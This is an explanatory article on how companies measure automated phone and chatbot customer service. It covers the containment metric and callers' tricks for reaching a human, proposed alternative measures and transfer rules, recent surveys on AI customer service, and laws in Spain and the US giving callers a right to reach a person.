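| Presses zero at once | Many systems reserve zero for an operator | A problem the system couldn't handle |
| Keeps pressing zero | The system transfers callers after several errors | A caller confused by the menu |
| Stays silent | The system assumes an old rotary phone | A rotary phone or a bad line |
| Mumbles or sings | Speech recognition fails and the system gives up | Poor speech recognition |
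| Chooses sales | Companies staff their sales lines well | Someone who wants to buy |
| Chooses Spanish | The queue is often shorter and the agents bilingual | A Spanish speaker |

Rankin recommended the last two to Graham based on gethuman's tests. But choosing the Spanish option lengthens the queue for people who need it.

Callers usually began by pressing zero at the first menu to reach an agent. When companies noticed that this accounted for many of their transfers, many removed the option, according to the Globe. Transfers then fell and containment rose, so the change looked like a success.

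The more persistent callers then found that they could reach an agent by staying silent. The system logged more calls in which nobody pressed or said anything. An engineer who assumed these callers were slow or confused might give them more time to answer, or rewrite a prompt that was already clear. If the company stopped transferring silent callers too, some would try the sales line. Where sales had a separate number, their calls would not appear in the service line's figures, and the sales department would take more calls and sell less per call.

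Automatic tuning could lead to the same mistake. The program on Orange's repair line received ten points for a transfer and lost one each time it failed to hear or understand the caller. If a caller stayed silent three times to get an agent, the program would have received seven points instead of ten. If callers tended to do this at one particular prompt, the program could have learned to avoid that prompt, even if it was a good one.

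English's volunteers had trouble keeping up as the codes changed. Some of the changes probably weren't meant to defeat the list, since companies also change their menus when their products change. The extreme case in 2006 was AOL, where the Seattle reporters had to press zero 18 times, which even Zirngibl found inexcusable. A spokeswoman replied that the menu had so many options that every caller should find one that fit.

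Lizanne Kaiser, a consultant at the call-center company Genesys, told Speech Technology about a business that locked callers into self-service to save money and ended up paying more. Callers pressed zero, hung up, or made errors on purpose to reach an agent. She gives no figures and doesn't name the business, but her account is plausible because the company pays for the time a caller spends getting past the menu as well as for the agent's time.

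Later, software did this for callers. Xconomy's *Led By Kayak Vets, GetHuman Will Fight Your Customer Service Battles* reports that GetHuman, under Allen, sold help with customer-service problems for $5 to $25. The company also offered a free call-back service, which Udell (2016) describes using for a dispute with the cable company Comcast in *Customer service and human dignity*. GetHuman phoned Comcast, worked through the menu, waited on hold, and called him when an agent was ready, making up to four attempts. Any attempt that failed inside the menu would have counted as a contained call, even though Udell was working and not on the line.

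### Companies that advertised a person

A few companies saw that they could attract customers by offering easy access to a person. Citi ran a television commercial in which a man sets his kitchen on fire while struggling with a phone menu. In *Two Sides Of The Same IVR*, a trade-magazine editorial, Schelmetic credits Citi as the first company to advertise easy access to a person. At least for a time, though, reaching a person at Citi was harder than the commercial implied. Udell remembers the Cheat Sheet telling Citi cardholders to press zero five times.

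Southwest Airlines sent every call straight to an agent, and at Nordstrom, operators answered the phone. Siemens went back to having people answer its US phone lines after customers asked for it, and a spokeswoman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that callers were "elated and surprised". English applied the idea at Kayak, where engineers took turns answering the phones and fixed the faults customers reported, so fewer people had to call about them.

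Sending every call straight to a person reduces containment to zero, so a manager with a containment target could never have proposed it. The policy was also expensive, given what agents cost. Southwest and Nordstrom show that a large company could afford it, but not that it was worth the money, since both differed from their competitors in many other ways.

### Surveys of callers in 2025 and 2026

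The dislike that English responded to has outlasted touch-tone menus. One of the better recent surveys is Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), because its sample of 4,073 American adults was nationally representative and its sponsor doesn't sell customer service. In it, 46% said they had come across AI in a financial company's customer service chatbot. Of these, 42% felt generally negative about the experience, 36% felt generally positive, and the rest had no opinion.

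Surveys for companies in the business tend to find stronger feelings. ServiceForge's *Keep Service Human* (2025) presents a poll of 6,000 people for a company that sells phone answering by humans. In the poll, 83% said they had at some point requested a real person instead of an AI agent or chatbot. Roughly a third said they would hang up if a business connected them to AI, a third said they would continue, and a third weren't sure. ServiceForge describes the first group as "every third job lost." In a similar poll in AnswerConnect's *AI is transforming the customer experience, but what do real customers think* (2026), 31% said they would hang up.

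Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports on a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, which sells AI agents. More than half said they tried to get around the bot, and 43.9% of those said they yelled "human" or "person". But 85% said they were likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

This seems to conflict with Smart Customer Service's *85% of Consumers Prefer Interacting with Humans vs. AI Agents*, which reports that 80.1% of consumers would prefer a human even if either was sure to resolve the issue. The results probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. People can prefer a human when they give up nothing to get one and still accept a machine that works. Neither survey asked them to choose between a machine now and a human in 20 minutes, the choice callers often face.

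Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found similarly mixed views. Half said that generative AI made service easier, and 87% said it was essential for companies using generative AI to also offer a human. Many people evidently want to be able to reach a human, even if they don't expect to need one every time.

YouGov's *A deep dive into British customer service preferences* found that 18% of people in Britain used chatbots to contact businesses, but only 1% named them as their favorite way to do so. Some gap was inevitable, because respondents could apparently report several channels they used but only one favorite. Still, the gap was proportionally far smaller for telephone calls, which 65% used and 31% named as their favorite.

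Headlines sometimes extend poll findings further, to subjects the question didn't cover. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) reports that more than 73% of 2,122 adults in a Johns Hopkins University poll wanted a legal right to deal with a real person, but the question was about medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, not customer support.

None of these surveys used data from actual calls. Asking respondents whether they have ever requested a human agent doesn't measure how often they do. Someone who asks on one call in eight has a 93% chance of having asked at least once after 20 calls, so ServiceForge's 83% could be accurate even if callers usually stay with the automated system. A threat to hang up is even harder to interpret, since someone with a blocked bank card may have no other way to get help.

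*Australians shun AI customer service for human help* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a finding by Twilio, which sells communications software, that 83% of Australians try to bypass AI agents. Twilio also found that people spend an average of 101 seconds trying to reach a person, while an AI interaction saves 63 seconds. If these times are people's own estimates, annoyance may have inflated the 101-second figure, because waits feel longer to people who resent them. The comparison also doesn't show that any individual caller would have done better by staying with the AI, since it might not have solved the problem.

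Anger is also an unreliable guide to results. The *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025), an online survey of 1,000 Americans by the consulting firm CCMC and Arizona State University, found that half of the people with a product or service problem said they had raised their voice about it, the highest share on record. It also found record satisfaction among people who complained, with 40% delighted or completely satisfied with the outcome. Some of the shouting may be practical. In 2006, The Seattle Times advised callers to try yelling because some systems detected anger and sent those calls to an agent sooner.

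## Measures and transfer rules proposed in place of containment

Before Paul English posted his first shortcuts in 2005, engineers at BBN had published a measure that gives a company no credit for callers who give up. Proposals over the next two decades changed either what a company counts once a call is over or when the system passes a caller to an agent.

### Agent seconds saved

Suhm and Peterson (2002), in *A Data-Driven Methodology for Evaluating and Optimizing Call Center IVRs*, proposed judging a phone system by the average agent time it saves per call, compared with sending every caller straight to an agent. Calls that go on to an agent can also save agent time if the system has already done part of the agent's work.

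In the method described in Peterson and Suhm's patent, the company records calls from the greeting to the end of any conversation with an agent. It lists the tasks the system can perform, such as identifying the caller or reading out information, and calculates each task's automation rate, which is the share of calls in which the system completed it. It then times agents doing the same tasks in the recordings, multiplies each task's automation rate by the time agents took, and adds up the results.

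The made-up example below uses the patent's standard estimates of 15 seconds of agent time for taking an account number and 40 seconds for reading out information.

| Out of 100 calls | Agent seconds saved per call | Original design | Agent option hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave account number, heard balance, hung up | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| Gave account number, went to an agent | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| Went to an agent with nothing done | 0 | 20 | 0 |
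| Hung up with nothing done | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| **Containment rate** | | **30%** | **60%** |
| **Average saving** | | **18.5 seconds** | **17 seconds** |

In the original design, the system takes the account number in 70% of calls and reads out the balance in 20%, so it saves 0.70 × 15 + 0.20 × 40 = 18.5 seconds per call. Hiding the agent option doubles containment but slightly lowers the saving, because ten callers who would have given their account number now hang up first.

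In the patent's example of 3,636 calls, the system fully automated 2%, and callers abandoned another 18.7% without getting anything useful. About nine in ten of the calls that never reached an agent were therefore failures. The system still saved an average of 13.4 seconds of agent time per call, nearly half of it by taking account numbers. That time was worth about 18 cents a call at the rate the Postal Service paid its agents.

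BBN also subtracted the time wasted when calls went to the wrong department, which averaged 2.8 seconds across all calls in the patent's example. *Lessons Learned from Deploying Natural Language Call Routing*, Suhm's article in Speech Technology Magazine, put the waste at one to three minutes per misrouted call. Statistics from a single department can't show all of this lost time, so BBN followed calls from the menu through to the agent.

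The recordings also show which tasks are worth automating. One BBN client had built an application for ordering phone directories, but fewer than 1% of the client's callers wanted one, and only 0.1% of calls reached the application. Suhm advised forgetting about directories and making the balance and payment functions easier to reach.

The main drawback is the cost of collecting the data. Peterson and Suhm offered a cheaper but less accurate version in which an analyst listens to a few hundred calls and fills in a checklist for each.

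A company could also inflate the figure, because the method counts a task as completed by the system whenever a call reaches a certain point in the call flow. If the system in the example read the balance to everyone who gave an account number, the measured saving would rise from 18.5 to 38.5 seconds, even though an agent would never have read the balance to someone calling about a fault. Comparing the log with what callers later told agents would expose this, but only for calls that reached an agent.

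The measure also leaves out the caller's time. A question that saves an agent 15 seconds counts as a gain even if the caller needs a minute to find the answer. A caller who gives up scores zero, the same as one who goes straight to an agent, so the measure neither rewards nor penalizes the company for losing callers.

### Separate rates for completed and abandoned calls

A simpler reform is to keep the containment rate but split the contained calls by how they ended, as the Postal Service's watchdog recommended in 2021.

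To do this, designers have to mark the points in the call flow where a caller has probably got what they came for, and log every request for an agent. Suppose 30 of 100 calls go to an agent, 40 end after a marked point, 10 end after the caller has asked for an agent without getting one, and 20 end somewhere else. The company can then report 40% completed, 10% refused and 20% unknown instead of 70% contained. If the marks are accurate, the system served between 40% and 60% of callers.

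The result depends on where the designers mark a call as completed. For example, they could count it as completed once the system has announced the website's address. The number of refused calls is harder to explain away, so a company that could publish only one of these numbers should probably publish that one.

Designers can also use the same log to find where in the menu callers hang up or leave for an agent. In an illustration by Peterson and Suhm, 9.6% of callers reached a backup method for entering their account number. Only 14% of those callers succeeded, and the rest hung up or went to an agent. The designers could not have identified which part to fix from an overall abandonment rate.

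### Repeat calls and first-contact resolution

A company can also check whether someone calls back from the same number within a set period, such as seven days, after each contained call. This check needs only phone numbers and call times, which are already in the log.

The period for counting repeat calls is a compromise, because a customer whose parcel still hasn't arrived may wait more than a week before calling again, but over a month many people will call about something new. Phone numbers are also an imperfect way to identify repeat callers, because an office may share one and a frustrated customer may try from another phone or walk into a branch.

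First-contact resolution is a stricter standard than containment, but its definitions differ on whether a transferred call can count as resolved. Microsoft (2026) defines it as fully resolving the issue without a callback, transfer or follow-up, and puts the industry average at 70–75%. Under this definition, a fraud victim's call counts as unresolved even if the system quickly sends the caller to the right agent. Speech Technology Magazine's *Ten Criteria for Measuring Effective Voice User Interfaces* counts a call as resolved whether the system or an agent solved the problem, and relies on callers' answers to the question "Did you accomplish your goal?"

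The earlier example of 100 problems, in which half of the callers who hung up called again, shows how much this matters. The last column adds a case in which the company hides the agent option and discouraged callers give up more often, so only a quarter of those who hang up call again. As before, agents solve every problem that reaches them, and nobody calls back about a solved problem.

| | Original design | Agent option hidden | System improved | Agent option hidden, callers discouraged |
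|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Contained calls followed by a repeat call | 21% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Resolved on first call, transfers count as failures | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Resolved on first call, by system or agent | 70% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Problems given up, out of 100 | 18 | 33 | 18 | 43 |

If half of the callers who hang up call back, the repeat-call rate distinguishes hiding the agent option from improving the system, which the containment rate can't do. But the discouraged callers produce the best repeat-call rate in the table, even though they give up on the most problems. A company could therefore improve its repeat-call rate by making the phone line so unpleasant that callers don't try again.

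Of these measures, only resolution by the system or an agent falls whenever the company hides the agent option. Microsoft's version doesn't change, because it counts the callers who would have reached an agent as failures whether or not the option is hidden, but at least the company doesn't score higher by losing them.

The better version depends on a survey, and a company can influence the result by choosing whom to ask. The Postal Service surveyed only callers who had finished a call flow. A survey texted the next day to a random sample of all callers, including those who hung up in the menu, would be harder to manipulate, though many people wouldn't answer.

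Microsoft also reports that satisfaction is 30% higher at centers with high first-contact resolution than at those struggling with repeat contacts. Solving problems the first time presumably pleases customers, but centers with simpler calls would also do better on both measures.

### Experts who listen to calls

*Caller Experience* (Evanini, Hunter and colleagues, 2008) introduced the 1-to-5 expert ratings that SpeechCycle's program learned to predict. According to the patent by Dayanidhi and colleagues, the expert listeners judge each call against the best possible conversation with a human who has the same information. They consider whether the system heard and understood the caller, gave helpful replies, and dealt with the reason for the call.

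Such a listener can recognize problems that don't appear in the log, like a system confidently answering the wrong question. The rating is also meant to exclude the caller's mood, so a polite call and a furious one should get the same score if the system handled them equally well.

The ratings were fairly consistent. When different experts rated the same 202 calls, two experts gave the same rating 54% to 59% of the time and were within a point 88% to 92% of the time. But Suendermann and colleagues also found calls that one expert rated 1 and another rated 5. In the patent's suggested procedure, experts whose ratings differ by more than a point listen to the call again, possibly after discussing it, until they roughly agree.

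*How am I Doing?* quotes the speech researcher Roberto Pieraccini's saying that "A 19 minute call takes 19 minutes to listen to." Companies have therefore looked for a measure in the call log that could replace the experts' ratings. Suendermann and colleagues compared the ratings of 446 calls with the share of the caller's utterances that the system had classified correctly or rightly rejected. The correlation was only 0.38 across individual calls, but it was 0.97 when they averaged the calls at each of the five rating levels.

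Those two figures are compatible because averaging removes most of the differences between individual calls. A company could perhaps use recognition accuracy to compare two versions of a system over thousands of calls, but it could learn little from it about any one caller. For example, a call gets a perfect score if the system correctly recognizes the caller's only word, "no", even if the caller then hangs up in disgust.

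The choice of calls can also skew the expert ratings. The experiment began with 1,500 calls and excluded those in which the caller did not interact with the system, for instance by saying nothing, which left 1,390. Silence was a standard trick for reaching an agent, so some of the excluded calls may have come from the callers who liked the system least.

A high rating for treatment also doesn't guarantee that the call succeeded. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* handles this better by having experts rate the quality of the whole conversation and separately label whether the user achieved their goal and how the user seemed to feel.

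### Setbacks and what caused them

A system can often automate a few more calls by giving callers more chances to be understood, but this further frustrates those it still doesn't understand. Witt analyzed this trade-off between the automation rate and the number of setbacks for speech systems in 2011.

Suppose 100 callers have to give an account number. The system understands 70 on the first attempt, 15 of the remaining 30 on the second, and only 3 of the remaining 15 on the third.

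| Attempts allowed | Callers understood | Total setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 |
| 2 | 85 | 45 |
| 3 | 88 | 57 |

The second attempt automates 15 more calls but adds 15 setbacks. The third automates 3 more and adds 12 setbacks, so the company has to decide whether one more automated call is worth four more setbacks. A manager who considers only the automation rate would allow the third attempt, and a fourth if it helped anyone.

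Setbacks are easy to count in the log when the system asks the caller to repeat something. But a company can lower that count by making the system accept anything it hears. Suendermann and colleagues point out that a bad recognizer that accepts even background noise rarely asks callers to repeat themselves. The caller then ends up in the wrong part of the menu, and the log shows no setback.

The conversational quality indicators of Higgins and colleagues cover more kinds of problems. People read a transcript and give each of the system's turns one of nine labels, such as "Does Not Understand", "Input Rejected", "Ignored Consumer" or "Bad Transfer". They also keep a running score of the conversation from 1 to 5. A drop in the score shows where something went wrong, and the label suggests why. Each label comes with a list of possible fixes.

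The running score is necessary because the same behavior can be good or bad. Asking a caller to confirm something once usually raised the score, but asking more than six times could do harm. "Unable to Resolve" means the system told the caller it couldn't help and didn't offer an agent. Even that sometimes raised the score when the request was beyond the system.

Three experienced customer service agents labeled about 530 calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh and 520 chats with four of LivePerson's commercial systems. In four of the five systems, "Does Not Understand" accounted for more than half of the drops in score. In the fifth, a retailer's sales assistant, over half came from unwanted or unsuitable help and another 10% from bad transfers, so better language understanding would not have fixed most of its problems.

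The bus line also shows why a rating at the end of a call isn't enough. Its average score fell to 2.44 at the worst point of the call but recovered to 3.78 by the end, about the same as the chat systems, whose scores had fallen much less.

A program trained on the labeled conversations predicted the labels fairly well, scoring 79% on a measure that combines missed labels and false alarms. It predicted the 1-to-5 quality score less accurately, at 60%. Higgins and colleagues estimate that perfect predictions would leave designers with 81% fewer possible fixes to consider at each turn. The indicators are therefore good for repairing a system but less suitable as a target, because a company could improve its figures by labeling only conversations that ran to the end, and because the labels describe what the system did, not whether the person got an answer.

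### Predicting failure during the call

All of these measures help designers after a call has ended. In *Complementary computing*, Horvitz and Paek (2007) wanted the system to recognize a failing call while the caller was still on the line. At Microsoft, where they worked, a speech system called VoiceDialer answered internal directory calls. It tried to match the name a caller said to one of more than 20,000 employees and put the call through.

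They obtained logs of about 60,000 calls from a period of roughly a year, which ended as follows (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding):

- VoiceDialer connected 45% of callers to the right person.
- 25% pressed a key to ask for an operator.
- 13% hung up.
- VoiceDialer sent 12% to an operator after making too many mistakes.
- It sent 6% to an operator because it concluded that the name wasn't in the directory.

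By the usual definition, VoiceDialer contained about 58% of calls, and more than a fifth of those were hang-ups.

Horvitz and Paek trained models to predict how a call would end and how much longer it would take. The models' inputs included the recognizer's confidence scores, what the caller had done so far, and whether the same name kept turning up. After the caller's first utterance, the models predicted the outcome correctly in 86% of calls, compared with 69% for always guessing the most common outcome. By the third utterance, their accuracy had fallen to 69%, perhaps because most of the easy calls were over, but was still 19 percentage points better than guessing the most common outcome at that point.

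AT&T's researchers had already predicted which calls would fail. Horvitz and Paek added the expected length of the call and the current wait for an operator. Their system compares the time a caller would need if transferred immediately with the time they would need if they stayed, including the wait for an operator if VoiceDialer fails anyway. With p for the chance that VoiceDialer succeeds, m for the average time the caller would still spend with it, and w for the wait, staying takes an average of

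m + (1 − p)w

and an immediate transfer takes w. Staying is therefore quicker only if pw is greater than m. If VoiceDialer has a 50% chance of success and needs another 30 seconds, the caller should stay only if the wait for an operator is longer than a minute.

The system repeats the comparison after each utterance, so it transfers more callers when operators are free and fewer when they are busy. It can also adapt when the recognizer gets worse, as happened at Microsoft whenever people joined and left the company and nobody updated the recognizer.

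Horvitz and Paek tested the rule by simulation on calls they had not used for training. With no wait for an operator, the rule transferred everyone immediately. As the assumed wait rose toward two minutes, it transferred fewer callers before they would have reached an operator anyway. At waits of 20, 40 and 60 seconds, calls were shorter on average than under VoiceDialer's fixed rule, which allowed at most four attempts.

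The simulation probably makes the rule look somewhat better than it would be in practice. It assumes that operators always give the right answer at once and that an extra transfer doesn't lengthen the queue for others. If the rule sent many more callers to the same number of operators, the wait would grow. The rule would then transfer fewer people, but some callers would already be waiting in the longer queue. The simulations of early transfers also covered only callers who had ended up with an operator, so they don't show how often the rule would have interrupted a call that was about to succeed.

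In this simple form, the rule counts only callers' time and treats operators as free, so it transfers everyone when there is no queue. Containment has the opposite flaw of ignoring callers' time. Horvitz and Paek also set out, but did not test, a fuller formula that adds the costs of the system, an operator, callers' frustration, and losing a caller who hangs up. To use it, a company would have to put a price on each of these and predict how many people hang up while waiting for an operator.

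### What the company has to price

A simpler case shows how much depends on those prices. Suppose that a call to an agent costs the company $6 and takes $4 worth of the caller's time. Trying the automated system first takes another $1 worth of the caller's time. The system succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the caller goes to an agent. An immediate transfer then costs $10, and staying costs an average of

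1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 11 − 10p

Staying is cheaper only if p, the chance of success, is greater than 0.1. That threshold is low, so even a company that fully counts its callers' time should let most of them try the system. But it should transfer a caller once the chance of success drops below 10%, for instance after two misunderstandings in a row.

If the company assigns no dollar value to the caller's time, a transfer costs $6 and staying costs $6 − $6p. Staying is therefore cheaper than an early transfer whenever p, the system's chance of success, is above zero.

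Hang-ups change the result again. Suppose that half of the callers whom the system fails hang up before they reach an agent.

| What the company counts | Cost of transferring now | Average cost of staying | Staying is cheaper if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's and caller's time, nobody hangs up | $10 | 11 − 10p | p is above 10% |
| Agent's time only, nobody hangs up | $6 | 6 − 6p | p is above zero |
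| Agent's and caller's time, half of failed callers hang up, hang-ups cost nothing | $10 | 6 − 5p | always |
| The same, but each hang-up costs $20 | $10 | 16 − 15p | p is above 40% |

If hang-ups cost nothing, keeping callers in the system is cheaper than transferring them, even when the system has no chance of helping them and the company counts the full value of their time. At a price of $20 per hang-up, the company should transfer anyone whose chance of success is below 40%.

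The company chooses that price, so it is the easiest part of the rule to manipulate. A manager who wants fewer transfers can lower the assumed cost of a hang-up from $20 to $5 without changing the menu. The rule also needs accurate probabilities. With a threshold of 10%, the model has to distinguish a 5% chance of success from a 15% one, and it can do this poorly even if it predicts the more likely outcome correctly in 86% of calls.

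### A program that learned when to use a human

Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos (2019), in *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, had a program learn the threshold by trial and error. A neural network tried to answer each message from a user, and a second program decided whether to send its answer or get one from a human agent. That second program earned these rewards:

- 2 points for using the network's answer when it was correct
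- 1 point for using a human
- minus 4 points for using the network's answer when it was wrong

Using a human earned 1 point, compared with 2 for a correct automated answer and −4 for a wrong one. If the network is right with probability q, its answer earns an average of 2q − 4(1 − q) points, which is more than 1 only if q is above five sixths, or about 83%. In another version, a correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3, which lowers the threshold to two thirds. On Orange's repair line, by comparison, keeping callers in the system earned more than transferring them if just over a third of those kept got an appointment.

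The test used 1,000 simulated conversations about booking a restaurant table. Nearly all included something absent from the network's training data, such as a user changing the location. The learning programs started with no training in when to call on a human. In the last two rows, the network also learned from the human's answers.

| | Correct replies | Conversations without an error | Replies from the network |
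|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 82% | 4% | 100% |
| With human help, network doesn't learn | 93% | 33% | 52% |
| With human help, network learns | 96% | 55% | 64% |
| The same, with milder penalty | 95% | 43% | 70% |

Learning from the humans let the network answer more messages with fewer errors. By the end, it could answer correctly 91% of the time without help, up from 82%. The milder penalty shifted work from humans to the network as intended, but raised the share of conversations with at least one error from 45% to 57%. The share of correct replies fell by less than two percentage points, so a company that checked only individual replies could easily have missed the increase in conversations with errors.

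Rajendran and colleagues assumed that the human was always right and immediately available. A phone company would have to account for the wait in the queue, and it couldn't pass single questions between the automated system and a human as freely as in a text conversation.

The harder problem is penalizing wrong answers. In the experiment, the test data supplied the correct reply every time, so the program could always check the network's answer. On a real phone line, a caller who gets a wrong answer may hang up. The company could apply a delayed penalty when someone calls back within a week, but the program would then get the same reward for callers who gave up for good as for satisfied ones.

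## Legal rights to reach a person

These measures and transfer rules are voluntary for companies, but some lawmakers have tried to give callers a legal right to reach a person. As of December 2026, Spanish law gives callers this right, and most of the companies it covers have until the end of the month to comply. In the United States, a bill in Congress and a proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, have not become binding, and a 2024 White House plan seems to have lapsed.

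### Spain's customer-service law

Spain enacted its law on December 26, 2025, and the official gazette, BOE, published it as *Ley 10/2025* (2025). It took effect two days later. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, gives December 28, 2026 as the deadline for companies to adapt their services. (The preamble still mentions six months, but the binding provision allows twelve.)

The law covers suppliers of water, gas and electricity, passenger transport, postal services, telecoms and finance, whatever their size. It also covers other consumer businesses that have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in annual revenue, or a balance sheet above €43 million. The law still applies if a company moves its call center abroad or hires a contractor to run it.

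Companies may not use an automated system as their only form of customer service. Callers can ask for a person from the main menu or at any point after that, and the same applies to chatbots. The law defines personal service as a human operator answering in real time, so an AI agent doesn't qualify even if it sounds human.

The company must answer 95% of these requests, "on average", in under three minutes, and it may not cut callers off because the wait is long. A caller unhappy with the agent can ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the call or, if that would take three minutes or more, may call back the same working day. The company must also offer a phone line and publish its contact details, and it may not make money from the calls. Much of this resembles the voluntary standards Paul English proposed in 2006.

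A second three-minute target applies to answering the call. An automated system can apparently meet this target without a person, as long as callers can explain why they are calling and ask for an operator.

Companies must measure their performance every year, publish the results, and pay an accredited auditor to check them. Some smaller companies can do this every two years. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied. But the auditor only has to confirm that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. A company that answered 90.5% of requests in time could report 95% and pass this check, even though 9.5% of requests waited too long, almost twice the 5% that the target allows.

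The required measurements don't include the share of callers who give up in the menu. Companies must also track customer satisfaction, but they can't survey customers until they have resolved the matter. That makes sense while a complaint is in progress, but the survey will probably miss callers who hung up before explaining their problem.

Violations fall under Spain's general consumer code, which treats them as minor unless aggravating conditions apply. The customer-service law itself sets no fines.

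### How a company could game the three minutes

The words "on average" allow a lenient reading. Suppose that out of 100 people who ask for an agent, 70 wait one minute, 25 wait eight minutes, and 5 wait an hour. Only 70% get through in under three minutes, so the company seems to miss the target badly. But if it leaves out the slowest five and averages the rest, it gets 2.8 minutes and can argue that it complied. The strict reading fits the law's purpose better, but regulators or courts may have to decide.

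Even under the strict reading, a company can offset slow answers in busy hours with fast ones in quiet hours. If 90% of requests come in quiet hours and the company answers 99% of those within three minutes, it can answer only 60% of busy-hour requests on time and still reach 95% for the year.

The on-time rate also depends on whether it includes callers who hang up in the queue. Suppose agents answer 76 of 100 requests in time and 4 late, and the other 20 callers give up. The rate is 76% if every request counts, but 95% if only answered ones do. A longer queue might raise the second figure by driving away people who would otherwise count as late. The law sets the target as a share of requests, so leaving out the hang-ups would probably violate the law. An auditor would have to check whether a company had done so.

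The target also gives managers a reason to neglect callers who have already waited too long. If one caller has waited four minutes and another two and a half, answering the more recent caller first protects the annual figure, because the other is already late. The ban on cutting people off keeps the late caller on the line but doesn't move them up the queue.

A company could also start the three-minute count late. The count should begin when the caller first asks for a person, but a system that fails to recognize "agent" twice may log only the third attempt. Auditors could catch this by listening to a sample of calls, but not by checking the automated log alone. A company could also have junior staff answer within three minutes even if they can't solve anything. The right to a supervisor limits this, but only for callers who know to ask for one.

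Reporting the share of callers who hang up in the queue and the average wait of the 5% who wait longest would expose most of these tricks, but the law requires neither measurement.

### Weaker rules for telecoms and banks

The preamble describes poor customer service as especially serious in telecoms and utilities. Utilities have to follow the full rule, but an amendment to Spain's telecoms law sets an easier one for telecoms companies. It gives callers no right to a supervisor and allows automated answering if the company guarantees personal service "en última instancia", roughly "as a last resort". A company could read that phrase as permission to send everyone through the whole menu first. The general law applies where the telecoms law has no rule of its own, so the three-minute target may still apply once a caller has asked for a person, but this isn't certain.

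Banks and insurers also have special rules. If they offer customer service by phone, they must provide a human operator, but they only have to answer as quickly as their staff and technology allow. They may not rely on a system that keeps callers from explaining their problem and requesting an operator. The general law's audits and penalties don't apply to them because, according to the preamble, financial supervisors already oversee these companies and a second set of audits would overlap with theirs.

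European Union law adds a narrower right for financial services sold at a distance. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 lets consumers request human intervention when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right mainly applies before a customer signs a contract, and afterwards only in justified cases. It would therefore help someone confused by a chatbot's explanation of a loan more reliably than someone phoning about a blocked card.

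### The 2024 plan against "doom loops"

In August 2024, the Biden administration announced a campaign against customer-service "doom loops", in which callers go through one menu and recording after another without reaching a person. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches New Effort to Crack Down on Everyday Headaches* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) would start work on a rule requiring the companies it oversees to let customers reach a human by pressing a single button. The FCC would consider similar requirements for phone, broadband and cable companies, and two federal departments would ask health plans to make people easier to reach.

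A single button would have solved the problems of disabled zero keys and questions asked before a transfer. The announcement set no limit on waiting time, so a caller might still have spent an hour on hold after pressing the button.

The FCC opened its inquiry that October. It asked about timely access to live representatives and the role of AI in customer support, according to tlp.law's *FCC Adopts NOI Seeking Input on Customer Service Practices* (2024). Engadget's *The FCC will review the broadband industry's lousy customer support* reported that the commissioners approved the inquiry three to two. Such an inquiry gathers information and doesn't bind any company.

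According to Customer Experience Dive, a senior official had said that the plans didn't need approval from Congress. This made them easy to start, but also let a new administration drop them without a vote. They seem to have gone no further. The FCC's March 2026 list of other government action on call centers included two bills and a Justice Department rule, but not the CFPB's plan or the FCC's own inquiry. That is only weak evidence, because the list was mainly about foreign call centers and robocalls.

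### The Keep Call Centers in America Act

U.S. Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* on July 29, 2025. Most of the bill aims to keep call-center jobs in the country, but one part would give customers a right to reach a person. A business that uses AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each call or chat and tell customers that they can ask for a human in the United States. If a customer asked, the business would have to transfer them "immediately". Where possible, customers could ask by saying "agent".

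The right would probably not cover traditional phone menus that respond only to key presses. A business has to offer the transfer only if it uses AI or if the customer is dealing with an employee abroad. The bill defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, which probably includes speech recognition but not a key-press menu. A company with such a menu and no employees abroad could therefore leave out the agent option and ignore the zero key without breaking the law.

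The bill also doesn't make clear what "immediately" means when every agent is busy. A company could argue that it has transferred callers once they join the queue. The Postal Service's containment rate was 69% or 81% depending on whether joining the queue counted as a transfer.

Under the bill, each business would certify once a year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, whether it had complied. It wouldn't have to publish waiting times or count the callers who gave up. The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. The fine of up to $10,000 a day applies to employers that move call-center work abroad without notice, not to those that refuse to transfer a caller.

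*Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Gallego's office, quotes strong support for the bill from the Communications Workers of America, a union. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that industry analysts feared the bill could create more problems than it solved. The bill sets no minimum business size, which is likely to be one problem. A self-employed plumber who used an AI system to answer calls at night would apparently need a human on standby. The FTC could exempt some businesses from disclosing where their staff are, but not from the rules on AI.

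The bill was still in committee in mid-2026, according to *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a page on the legislative tracker PolicySoup. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The FCC's rules for cable and phone companies

American cable companies are already legally required to answer calls, including transferred calls, within 30 seconds at least 90% of the time in each quarter. This is stricter than Spain's three minutes, but the companies don't have to buy equipment or run surveys to measure compliance unless complaints show a "clear failure to comply". A company that doesn't measure its waiting times is unlikely to know it is missing the target. The target also applies only under normal conditions, which could excuse long waits during an outage, when many customers need to call.

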